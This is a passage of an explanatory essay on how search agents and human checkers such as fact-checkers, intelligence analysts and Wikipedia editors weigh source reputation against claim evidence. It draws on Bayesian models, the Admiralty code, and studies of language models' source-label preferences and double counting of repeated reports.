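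The online essay *Biased information as anti-information* reaches the same result with a statistical model in which each argument is a random data point and someone suppresses the points they dislike. A weak point that gets through can then shift the estimate away from the side it seems to favour. This reasoning works only if the agent has good reason to think the source looked hard and would have used anything better it found. A hospital page's failure to name a study, for example, wouldn't justify lowering the probability that magnesium helps, since the hospital wasn't trying to make its strongest case.

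### Readers who can't spot a bad argument

A source's reputation still matters to a reader who can't judge its argument, even if the argument is complete and genuine. Scott Alexander describes this problem in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposes a drastically different ancient history, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Many were as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

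Alexander's rule is that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should keep the original probability. Suppose instead that an agent finds the supporting argument convincing for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the fringe outlet's word. On such a subject, the agent should assign a probability of 14% to a claim backed by a brilliant argument on an unknown website, and 50% to a claim the strong outlet makes without support.

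An agent therefore needs to know how well it can judge arguments on the subject. Its developers could measure this on claims whose truth they already know. The agent could also use Alexander's method and read the best case for a contrary conclusion before deciding. If both cases seem nearly proven, it probably can't judge either. The biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues suggest that models should usually discount their reactions, since even strong models changed their probabilities too much.

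There can also be too much evidence for even a competent reader to assess. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of global warming, where so many observations are relevant that someone who tries to check them personally may do worse than someone who tries to pick a good authority.

If an agent applied this policy everywhere, though, it could never learn that the experts were wrong. Alexander limits it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks that only people who follow arguments to strange conclusions can discover that something basic is wrong. An agent can check arithmetic itself, so it can count the neurologist's duplicated patients regardless of how much it trusts blogs. Accepting a machine-checked proof requires even less judgement.

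### When the source's reliability is itself uncertain

The calculations so far treated each outlet's ratio as fixed. In practice the agent has to estimate it, and an implausible report may be stronger evidence about the outlet's reliability than about whether the claim is true. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of this in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a later model by Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source always tells the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random and endorses a claim with probability *a*, usually set at 0.5.

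Let *h* be the probability of the claim and *r* the probability that the source is reliable. After the source endorses the claim, they become:

new *h* = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*]

new *r* = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

The strong outlet fits this model if *r* is 80%. It would then endorse a true claim 90% of the time (80% plus half of the remaining 20%) and a false one 10% of the time. The fringe outlet fits if *r* is 20%. A report of the hidden trial therefore raises its probability to 50% if it comes from the strong outlet and to 14% if it comes from the fringe outlet, as before. But the report also lowers trust in the outlet, from 80% to 44% for the strong one and from 20% to 5% for the fringe one. If the claim had started at a probability of 90%, the same report would have raised trust in the strong outlet to 88%.

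People also judge sources by how surprising their claims are. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which, for example, a nurse or a drug addict recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. Participants' trust in the speaker depended partly on how expected the advice was, and their belief in the advice depended partly on who gave it.

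The habit is dangerous for an agent with a poor starting estimate. Suppose a strong outlet reports three unrelated pieces of recent news, all true, and the agent, relying on out-of-date memory, gives each a 10% chance. Its trust in the outlet falls from 80% to 44%, then 14%, then 3%. When it reconsiders all three reports with that lower trust, it gives each about a 13% chance, whereas it would have given each 50% if it had kept its trust at 80%. Claude also started from a poor estimate when it doubted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

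The model exaggerates how fast this happens, because it includes no sources that are usually right. The result also depends on *a*. If an unreliable outlet would make this particular claim only 5% of the time, the first report would raise trust to 89%, because a random guesser would be unlikely to hit on it. But such a low figure is hard to justify when the agent found the page by searching for the claim.

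Updating trust in this way may not produce more accurate beliefs. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports about one claim from a source of unknown reliability. Some agents used Bovens and Hartmann's model and some used Olsson's, which allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. Others assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. When the agents began with no view about the claim, their final beliefs were about equally accurate. None did well when the source lied consistently, because an agent that starts with some trust takes consistent lies as confirmation.

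Agents that adjust their trust in sources can also end up with opposite beliefs. In *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), simulated agents started with the same views, and each received its own random stream of evidence of equal quality. Even without communication, some groups of agents that adjusted their trust split, with one member more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure it was false. Comparable agents with fixed trust never split this way unless they communicated. Two runs of the same search agent could diverge similarly if they opened different pages first and carried forward their revised trust in the outlets.

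It is safer to estimate reliability from known outcomes. Merdes and colleagues compare this to evaluating a pregnancy test by finding out which women were pregnant. For an outlet, it means checking a sample of old reports whose truth is now clear. Language models respond to stated track records, so an invented one could do real harm. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed the same wrong answer more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy for its source.

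If nobody has measured the outlet's accuracy, the agent can look for independent confirmation. If a second strong outlet, with its own sources, also reports that the company hid the trial, the odds that it did become 1/9 × 9 × 9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. The agent's trust in each outlet then returns to exactly 80%, so the surprising report no longer counts against the outlet that published it.

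### Copies and partial copies

If the second page copies the strong outlet's report, the right answer is still 50%. An agent that treats the two pages as independent gets 90%, and another copy would take it to 99%. The agent would also restore its trust in the outlet for no good reason.

Many pages fall between a copy and an independent report. If the second outlet relies on the same insider but also phones the company, its report might have a further ratio of 2, which would bring the probability to 67%. For measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the value of *k* equally accurate reports when the correlation between their errors is ρ:

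equivalent number of independent reports = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under 2, so an agent would learn more from one page with a different origin than from the ninety extra reports.

Strong models can handle partial dependence between reports if the prompt states how large it is. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly the errors within a source were correlated, so the team could calculate the exact answer. The table shows how much weight the models gave three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

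| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Haiku counted much of the same evidence repeatedly. When the three reports were perfect copies, it still gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability. Both ran without extended reasoning, so the table isn't a fair comparison between models.

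Telling the models to count each source once did not reliably help. When the reports shared a source but had independent errors, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and moved further from the correct answer, because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction also hurt Haiku's performance in that case, but improved it when the reports were perfect copies.

On the web, an agent has to discover for itself that sources depend on one another. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 sets of pages, with each set repeating a fictional claim. In one set, every page said that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them led back to an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, presented such claims as established in 29% to 96% of the sets. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models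 did so in at most 5%, and they still accepted most claims that independent records supported.

Part of that success came from the wording of the original post. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted most of the claims with a single origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished sharply between one shared origin and two independent ones.

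A model can also recognise that two papers come from the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with erenumab, a drug for preventing migraines. Given a report from a trial called STRIVE and asked which of two further papers came from a different trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly all ten times. In separate calls that asked for an overall judgement, it marked a later analysis of STRIVE as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened with treatments for asthma and kidney disease. In two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four calls in five to none. The repeated calls used identical inputs, so the evidence covers only five medical topics and doesn't show how often the error occurs in general.

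Trial registration numbers make it unusually easy to find reports that share an origin. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that an agent can't always identify shared origins from the reports' content, because two witnesses may independently write the same sentence, and one witness's account may reach the agent in two very different versions. Bara also had a language model write up to 32 reports from a single body of evidence, then combined them as if they were independent. The share of the resulting uncertainty ranges that contained the true value fell from 94.0% with one report to 26.3% with 32.

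Removing similar-looking reports is a poor remedy. In one of Bara's tests, changing how the reports were presented altered a filter's count of separate groups by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of true origins altered it by only 0.04. According to *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), mistaking a repeated report for a new observation counts the evidence twice, and the opposite mistake throws evidence away. An agent that deletes pages because they sound alike could therefore discard a real second witness's account of the hidden trial and keep a well-paraphrased copy of the first.

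## How fact-checkers, intelligence analysts and Wikipedia editors separate source from claim

Fact-checkers, intelligence analysts and Wikipedia editors were weighing reputation against evidence long before search agents existed. They follow written rules and working habits that an agent could copy, and rarely calculate likelihood ratios. Researchers have tested how well some of these rules and habits work.

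### How fact-checkers read

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what others say about it before reading it closely. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants thought aloud while judging live websites. They could search the web as they normally would, but had only a few minutes for each task.

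One task used two articles about bullying in schools. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two sites, and 60% of the students preferred the College's.

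The College's article looked scientific, with an abstract, a doctor's byline and ten references. Seven of the historians mentioned the references, and several said they trusted the site because of them. But four of the ten led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo blogs and a legal advocacy group.

One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds and read about the organisation on Wikipedia, which described it as socially conservative and explained the split. When he returned to the article a little over a minute later, he noticed its advice that schools should single out no group for protection. Because of what he had read about the College, he now took this to be partly about gay pupils, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

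Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising pay to Danish levels would raise food prices and cut jobs. The site called itself a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both, but neither website disclosed this. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, compared with six historians and 40% of the students. One historian tried to read laterally but searched only for the site's name, typed as two words, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Wineburg and McGrew suggest putting the name in quotation marks and adding words such as "funding" or "who is behind".

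In the third task, participants had to find out who paid the legal fees of nine school students who sued California over its protections for teachers' jobs. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The university students found him fastest, in 102 seconds on average, while the fact-checkers took 128. But the fact-checkers chose better sources and were more likely to confirm the answer. They also practised what Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, which means studying the list of results before opening any. One scanned the list for nearly 20 seconds and skipped the top three results, all from Welch's own organisation.

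| Average score | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The College's website | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's website | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| minimumwage.com | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Who paid the legal fees | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The scoring also favoured lateral reading, since participants earned points on the first two tasks for learning who was behind a site. Nobody scored them on whether Danish wages raise food prices, and a lobbying firm could be right about that. The study is good evidence that lateral reading exposes hidden interests quickly, but it doesn't show that lateral reading can establish whether a claim is true.

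Leaving a page also achieves little if the reader just believes the next one. One fact-checker read on SourceWatch, a website about lobbying groups, that the Employment Policies Institute was a front for the public relations firm. SourceWatch quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. In little more than two minutes, the fact-checker had followed the citation to a National Public Radio story, searched it for the institute's name, and traced the claim to someone who had been there.

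Tracing a claim can also show that it has no reliable source. In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that a Virginia school textbook contained the claim that thousands of Black soldiers fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under General Stonewall Jackson. The textbook's author had done her research online, partly on the website of a group that honours Confederate soldiers. Wineburg and McGrew point out that the only Confederate document on drafting Black soldiers dates from the last weeks of the war, when Jackson had been dead for almost two years. An agent that trusted the textbook because a school used it would in effect have been trusting that group's website.

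### Why the verdict falls on the claim

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies organisations that follow its code. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to apply the same standards of evidence to equivalent claims "regardless of who made the claim". If a Nobel laureate and the supplement shop both said that magnesium stops all migraines, both claims would get the same verdict.

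The code also sets rules for how fact-checkers reach a verdict. They choose claims mainly for their reach and importance, and where possible ask the person who made the claim for evidence. They use primary sources when suitable ones exist, and check each key element of the claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. The published check must include the evidence for and against the claim, with links so that readers can repeat the work.

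Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, helped develop the code in 2016. In *International networks*, it commits to following the same process for every check and letting "the evidence dictate our conclusions". PolitiFact, an American organisation, describes its final step in more detail. The reporter who researched the claim proposes a rating, and three editors vote on it. They consider whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker provided evidence and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements.

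Reputation still matters, but mainly for the sources that fact-checkers use as evidence. The IFCN code requires fact-checkers to disclose any interest that could affect those sources' accuracy. If a fact-checker quoted a researcher on the benefits of magnesium, they would have to tell readers if a maker of magnesium tablets had paid for the research. A speaker's history of false claims may justify closer checking, but it can't replace evidence in the verdict.

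An agent can't always copy this rule. Fact-checkers can drop a claim they can't settle, but an agent's user may need an answer today. If an agent has only one page and no way to test the claim, ignoring the speaker's past accuracy would discard the best information it has. It should then tell the user that its estimate rests on the source's record. PolitiFact also puts the burden of proof on the speaker, which is reasonable for politicians. But an agent that finds no evidence for a claim should normally call it unsupported rather than false, since it may still be true.

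### The Admiralty code

Britain's naval intelligence division devised the Admiralty code around the time of World War II, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
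| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter grade depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, while the number depends on whether the report makes sense and fits what is known from other sources. The officer is supposed to choose each grade without considering the other. An analyst then uses both to decide how much weight to give the report.

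A source graded E has a bad record, and one graded F is new and has no record, so F is not a worse grade than E. An agent should likewise distinguish a site with a history of hoaxes from a specialist's blog that nobody has rated.

Suppose analysts are investigating whether the maker of the magnesium tablet hid a trial. A former employee who has already sold three false stories tells them it did, so they rate the source E. A nurse who worked on the trial and a hospital's payment records then independently confirm the story. The report is now rated E1, and the analysts can believe it because of the nurse and the records. They should still be suspicious of the employee's next story.

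Suppose an accountant at the company, whose earlier tips all proved correct, reports that the trial took place at a particular clinic in March. The clinic's lease ended in January, and its former staff deny any involvement. This report is A5. It is probably wrong, but the analysts should ask how the accountant knows before discarding it, because the accountant may have repeated a colleague's mistake or the staff may be lying. If the officer had summarised both this report and the employee's as "medium", the analysts wouldn't know that only the accountant's needs another question.

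### Do officers keep the grades apart?

Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968. Of the graded reports, 87% had matching reliability and accuracy ratings, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2, according to Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources should produce more true reports. Samet notes that when an officer knows nothing else, the expected accuracy of a report is the reliability of its source. But if three-quarters of graded reports are B2, the grade gives an analyst little help in choosing between them.

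*Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, 2019) suggests another explanation. A B2 rating makes a report sound useful without making the officer seem overconfident, so it is a safe choice for someone who may have to defend the rating later.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course graded the source differently from their school about 15% of the time, and the information 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their grading.

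Samet studied how 37 Army captains who had almost finished an intelligence course interpreted the grades. Ten treated the letter and the number as independent. The other 27 expected the two to match, so if they knew only that a source was a C, they thought a 3 was the most likely number. The captains also estimated the chance that a report was true, first from both grades together and then from each grade alone.

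| Average estimate | From the letter alone | From the number alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 18% | 93% | 75% |
| A5 | 86% | 21% | 38% |

The number grading the information influenced their estimates much more than the letter grading the source. Lowering the information's grade by one step reduced the estimates about as much as lowering the source's grade by two.

For both reports, the combined estimate lies between the separate ones, as if the captains had taken a weighted average. Bayes' rule can give a very different answer. If the accountant's report has a 21% chance of being true based on everything else known, and the accountant is as good a source as the strong outlet in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 9, the probability rises to 71%. The captains' 38% might still be sensible if they assumed that the officer had already considered the source before marking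 the report "improbable". An analyst can't tell from the grade whether the officer did, and one who guesses wrong will count the source twice or not at all.

The words on the scale were ambiguous too. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combined grades, but one thought "fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of being true and another thought it meant 80%.

A later experiment with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts complicates the finding that the number outweighs the letter. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but saw no clear difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated information from the better source higher in all three comparisons. A developer who wants an agent to judge a claim should therefore probably ask it how likely the claim is to be true, because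 the word "trustworthy" may draw its attention to the source.

It is also uncertain whether conflicting grades make analysts less consistent. Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that they do, but a reanalysis with a different measure of inconsistency did not support this. The most consistent judgments came from pairs of grades that differed moderately, such as A3.

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. The Army would still keep that record separately, perhaps with different figures for different subjects, and use it as the estimate when an analyst knew nothing else. Irwin and Mandel listed questions for analysts to ask about each report. Benjamin Icard proposed nine categories that combine an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content. His scheme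 would separate an honest mistake from a lie, which the single probability can't do.

A single probability is the clearest answer to give a user, but an agent should store the source's record, the evidence and the claim's origin with it. If two officers both reach 80% by relying on the nurse's account, an analyst who combines only their figures will count that account twice.

### Wikipedia's rules

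Most of Wikipedia's editors are anonymous volunteers, so readers have no reason to trust their expertise. The site makes them cite published sources and forbids them to add their own research. An editor who repeated the neurologist's calculation and found the same duplicated patients couldn't cite that result as a source, although routine arithmetic is allowed.

Wikipedia editors judge sources using a guideline called *Reliable sources*. The work, its author and its publisher can all affect reliability, and the guideline favours publishers with a reputation for checking facts. Editors must also judge whether the source is reliable for the particular statement. The supplement shop's website would do as a source for the shop's address but not for the effects of magnesium. A good newspaper may be enough for an election result but too weak for a medical claim. Wikipedia's medical guideline favours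 reviews of many studies over any single trial, so editors might well leave out both the journal's magnesium trial and the blog post that corrects it.

When Wikipedia editors disagree about a source, they discuss it on the article's talk page or a public noticeboard. A list of "perennial sources" summarises recurring disputes. An outlet normally joins the list after two substantial discussions or one formal consultation, and absence from the list doesn't count for or against an outlet. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should normally avoid deprecated sources altogether. In 2017, editors decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* for most purposes, but an article about the newspaper can still cite it for what it printed.

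The list sometimes rates parts of an outlet separately. It rates articles by *Forbes* staff as generally reliable and those by outside contributors as generally unreliable, unless the contributor is an expert. The business magazine's 93.3% average did not show this distinction. Editors reach these ratings through discussion, though, and have not measured how often each group is wrong.

Wikipedia editors usually can't cite blogs and other self-published pages, but they can cite an established expert's page if reliable, independent publishers have already published that person's work in the same field. Linus Pauling's chemistry papers, for example, would not have qualified him on vitamin C. The exception also doesn't cover a capable outsider with no publications, however good the evidence on the page. Because it relies on earlier editors and referees to identify experts, it still depends indirectly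 on where work was published.

This exception doesn't extend to claims about living people, for which Wikipedia editors may not use a self-published source, however expert its author, unless people are writing about themselves. If the medical guideline allowed it, editors might cite the neurologist's blog for the statement that the trial counted some patients twice, but not for an accusation that the lead researcher did so deliberately. An expert may be just as likely to be right about a living person, but a mistake could ruin someone's reputation, and a blog has no editor or lawyer to stop it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true, but not how high that probability must be before someone publishes the claim.

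### Whose judgement the list contains

Critics argue that the list turns editors' political views into rules about sources. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger called for abolishing its source blacklists in his *Nine Theses on Wikipedia* (2025). There is some evidence of a slant. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza, in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024), used a dataset of nearly 30 million citations and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets that editors cite. Differences in the outlets' rated reliability did not explain the lean.

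Defenders reply that the guideline allows biased sources if they are accurate, and that editors have also deprecated left-wing outlets such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. The discussions are public and anyone with new evidence can ask to reopen one, which makes the process more open than most commercial outlet ratings. But openness can't correct a slant that most of the people in the discussion share, and a few left-wing examples don't show that editors apply one standard to both sides. Yang and Colavizza's result doesn't settle whether the list is slanted either, because they studied citations, which depend on much besides the list, and the reliability ratings they used could themselves be slanted.

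An agent can reasonably use the list to find known problems with an outlet, and the linked discussions often give specific examples to check. It shouldn't treat the list, a Wikipedia article about the outlet and a language model's answer as independent judgements, because the same editors may have written the list and the article, and the model was probably trained on both.

### What an agent can copy

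Lateral reading suits an agent well because it needs only a few searches, but doing it for every page would take too many. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before they reached a conclusion about minimumwage.com, so an agent that did the same for 300 pages would open 1,800 more. It could instead check only the pages that support its main conclusions and reuse what it learns about each outlet. If those were 15 pages from 10 unfamiliar outlets, it would make about 60 visits.

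An agent should find it easier than an officer in a field exercise to keep separate records for source and claim. It can store a letter for the source, a number for the claim and the reasons for both for each of hundreds of pages, and revise the number when new evidence arrives. But keeping more records won't help if the agent bases the number on the letter, as many officers seem to have done.

Some checks need a person. Fact-checkers ask speakers for their evidence, and the *New York Times* reporter had to visit a building to discover that the institute seemed to have no office. An agent can find the results of such checks if somebody has published them. For a small company or local blog, often nobody has, so the source stays at F however many pages the agent reads.

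Human checkers also face consequences that an agent doesn't. Wineburg and McGrew think that fact-checkers were so alert partly because they could lose their jobs over mistakes. The IFCN code requires organisations to publish corrections and try to ensure that users of the original see them. An agent's error may reach one user in a private conversation, where no editor or rival will notice it. PolitiFact's vote is also hard to imitate, since three runs of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Wikipedia's rule on living people was written for anonymous editors who can't vouch for an accusation themselves. An agent is in much the same position, so it should have a source with an accountable publisher before it repeats an accusation against a named person.

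## What happens when only the source label changes

Army officers who used the Admiralty code often gave the source and the information matching grades, which suggests that one grade influenced the other. Researchers can test a language model for the same effect by showing it one text under two source labels, such as a journal's name and a blog's. Because the text stays the same, it can't explain a change in the model's answer. Huber and colleagues ran a similar test on human reviewers, sending them the same finance paper under either a Nobel laureate's name or a beginner's.

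Many language models favour whichever option comes first or last, so experimenters usually show each pair of texts in both orders. This separates the effect of position from the model's source preference, which is its tendency to choose or believe an item because of its label when the content is equally good.

A source label can carry information about accuracy that the text lacks, and a good judge would then use it, so a source preference isn't necessarily a fault. Calling it a mistake requires knowing how informative the label was, and few of these experiments measured that.

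### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* uses 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about people, buildings and events that don't exist, so a model can't answer from its training data. The sources are fictional too: government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model is given two small tables that differ on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and has to choose one answer.

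The researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A when neither table had a source. They then labelled both tables and recorded it again:

source preference = P(A | labels) − P(A | no labels)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither A nor answer B has a source label. When A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user, that probability rises to 70%. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference the model already had for A.

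The experiment covered 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

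The tables never contained enough information to answer the question. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models still gave it an average probability below 4%.

The ranking is reasonable. Suppose a civil registry gets dates of birth right 95% of the time and a social media user 70%, and exactly one of them is right here. The odds in favour of the registry are (0.95 × 0.30) to (0.05 × 0.70), or about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A model that began at 50% should therefore move 39 points towards the registry. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the experiment, moved only 3.4 points when a government source contradicted a social media user. If the invented accuracy figures were right, that model would be giving the label too little weight.

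### Repeating a weak source

The same models no longer followed their ranking of sources when the weaker source's table appeared twice. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting social media claim presented in three ways. The results table shows how far each version moved the models' average preference, compared with showing one table from each source.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift (points) |
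|---|---|
| One account, in two identical tables | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 |
| Two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 |

In the first two versions, every model ended up preferring the social media claim. In the third, the models kept their preference for the government.

A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, so the first shift should have been zero. Two accounts might corroborate each other, but it shouldn't matter whether they appear in the same table. The difference between 33.9 and 6.2 therefore comes from the layout alone. Responding to layout is a mistake however trustworthy governments and social media users are, so this difference is the study's best evidence of bad judgement. *Whose Facts Win?* compares the mistake to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

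This weakness could matter a great deal for web agents, which often find the same claim on many pages. But the 30-point shift is a poor estimate of what a current search agent would do. The experiment measured the models' immediate choice between two answers, without any reasoning, and none of the models is close to today's best. In *LaunderBench*, GPT-5.5 rarely accepted a claim just because many pages repeated it.

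### Real journals and newspapers

Testing how a model treats a journal or newspaper in its training data requires real source names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used them to test 12 mostly small models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4. In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of a research paper with the same meaning but different journal or conference names. The version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision.

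So the models weren't simply choosing the most famous name. The journal's editors are much better at judging a drug trial than an image-recognition system, and a single rating for the outlet wouldn't reflect that difference. The models took less account of the field when ranking some other venues. They ranked the broad journals *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour* highly in every field, and they placed *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

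The 96% shows that the preference is consistent, but not how strong it is. If a model always takes the option it rates higher, a label that adds almost nothing to the rating will still win every comparison between two equivalent texts. To measure the preference's strength, an experimenter has to make the text with the preferred label worse and see when the model switches to the other text.

Khan and colleagues also used real news. For each of 3,855 events, they gave a model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked it to pick one. They hid the outlets' names, showed them or swapped them between articles. In most of the larger models, showing the names increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the names were swapped, the models largely chose by name, so they could pick a right-leaning article if it carried a left-leaning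 outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

The experiment's prompt asked which article had the higher "journalistic standards", and the outlet's name is fair evidence of that. An article seldom shows whether the reporter phoned the people involved or whether an editor checked the quotations, so a careful human reader would also have been misled by the swapped names. The experiment shows that outlet names strongly influence these models, but it can't show that the influence is too strong, because nobody established which articles were more accurate.

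Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, avoided the problem of the prompt by asking models to answer a question and cite their sources. Each of the 1,340 questions came with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event from 2024. The team measured the tilt in the citations:

citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

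All five models tilted modestly to the left, scoring between 5.0% and 10.6%. A score of 10% means that 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. The tilt shrank when the team removed the outlets' names and almost reversed when they swapped the names. Standard methods for ranking search results showed much less tilt, and swapping the names barely affected them.

GPT-4o identified an article's political leaning 64% of the time from the text alone, when guessing would give about 50%, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. This doesn't prove politics caused the tilt. Human annotators judged most of the paired articles in a sample equally relevant, but nobody compared the articles' accuracy. The models may have favoured outlets they associate with reliable reporting, outlets that share a political slant they absorbed in training, or both. Dai and colleagues warn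 that hiding outlet names would remove a useful sign of credibility.

A model that relies on source names also has to recognise them. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. The publisher was the same, so the drop did not reflect a difference in reliability. The team also warns that an impostor could gain trust by using a name that looks like a respected one.

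### Agents searching the live web

In these experiments, the researchers chose the options, but in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 agents search the web for themselves. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, which are recent but not the strongest available. The 4,822 requests asked for products, places to stay or scholarly papers, and the agent could select any of the results it found.

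Real search results differ in quality, so a site might do well simply because it has better items. To allow for this, the team compared matched pairs:

1. A separate language model, which can't see the sources, judges which of the user's requirements each result meets.
2. Two results from different sites form a pair if they meet exactly the same requirements.
3. The agent sees the list several times, in an order that puts every result in every position once.
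4. For each position, the team compares whether the agent selected one result there with whether it selected the other there.

Some sites face tougher competition than others. The team therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors who haven't all met the same opponents. It gives each site a rating β, with the average site at 0, which the team converted into a preference score:

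preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2))

Here ν reflects how often the agent selects both results or neither. If β is 0.4 and ν is 2, the score is about 0.10, so the agent is expected to select that site's items about 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

Every agent preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and the agents mostly agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

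The team then paired items that differed by one requirement, to see whether the agent would choose the worse item when it came from a preferred site. They counted only the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

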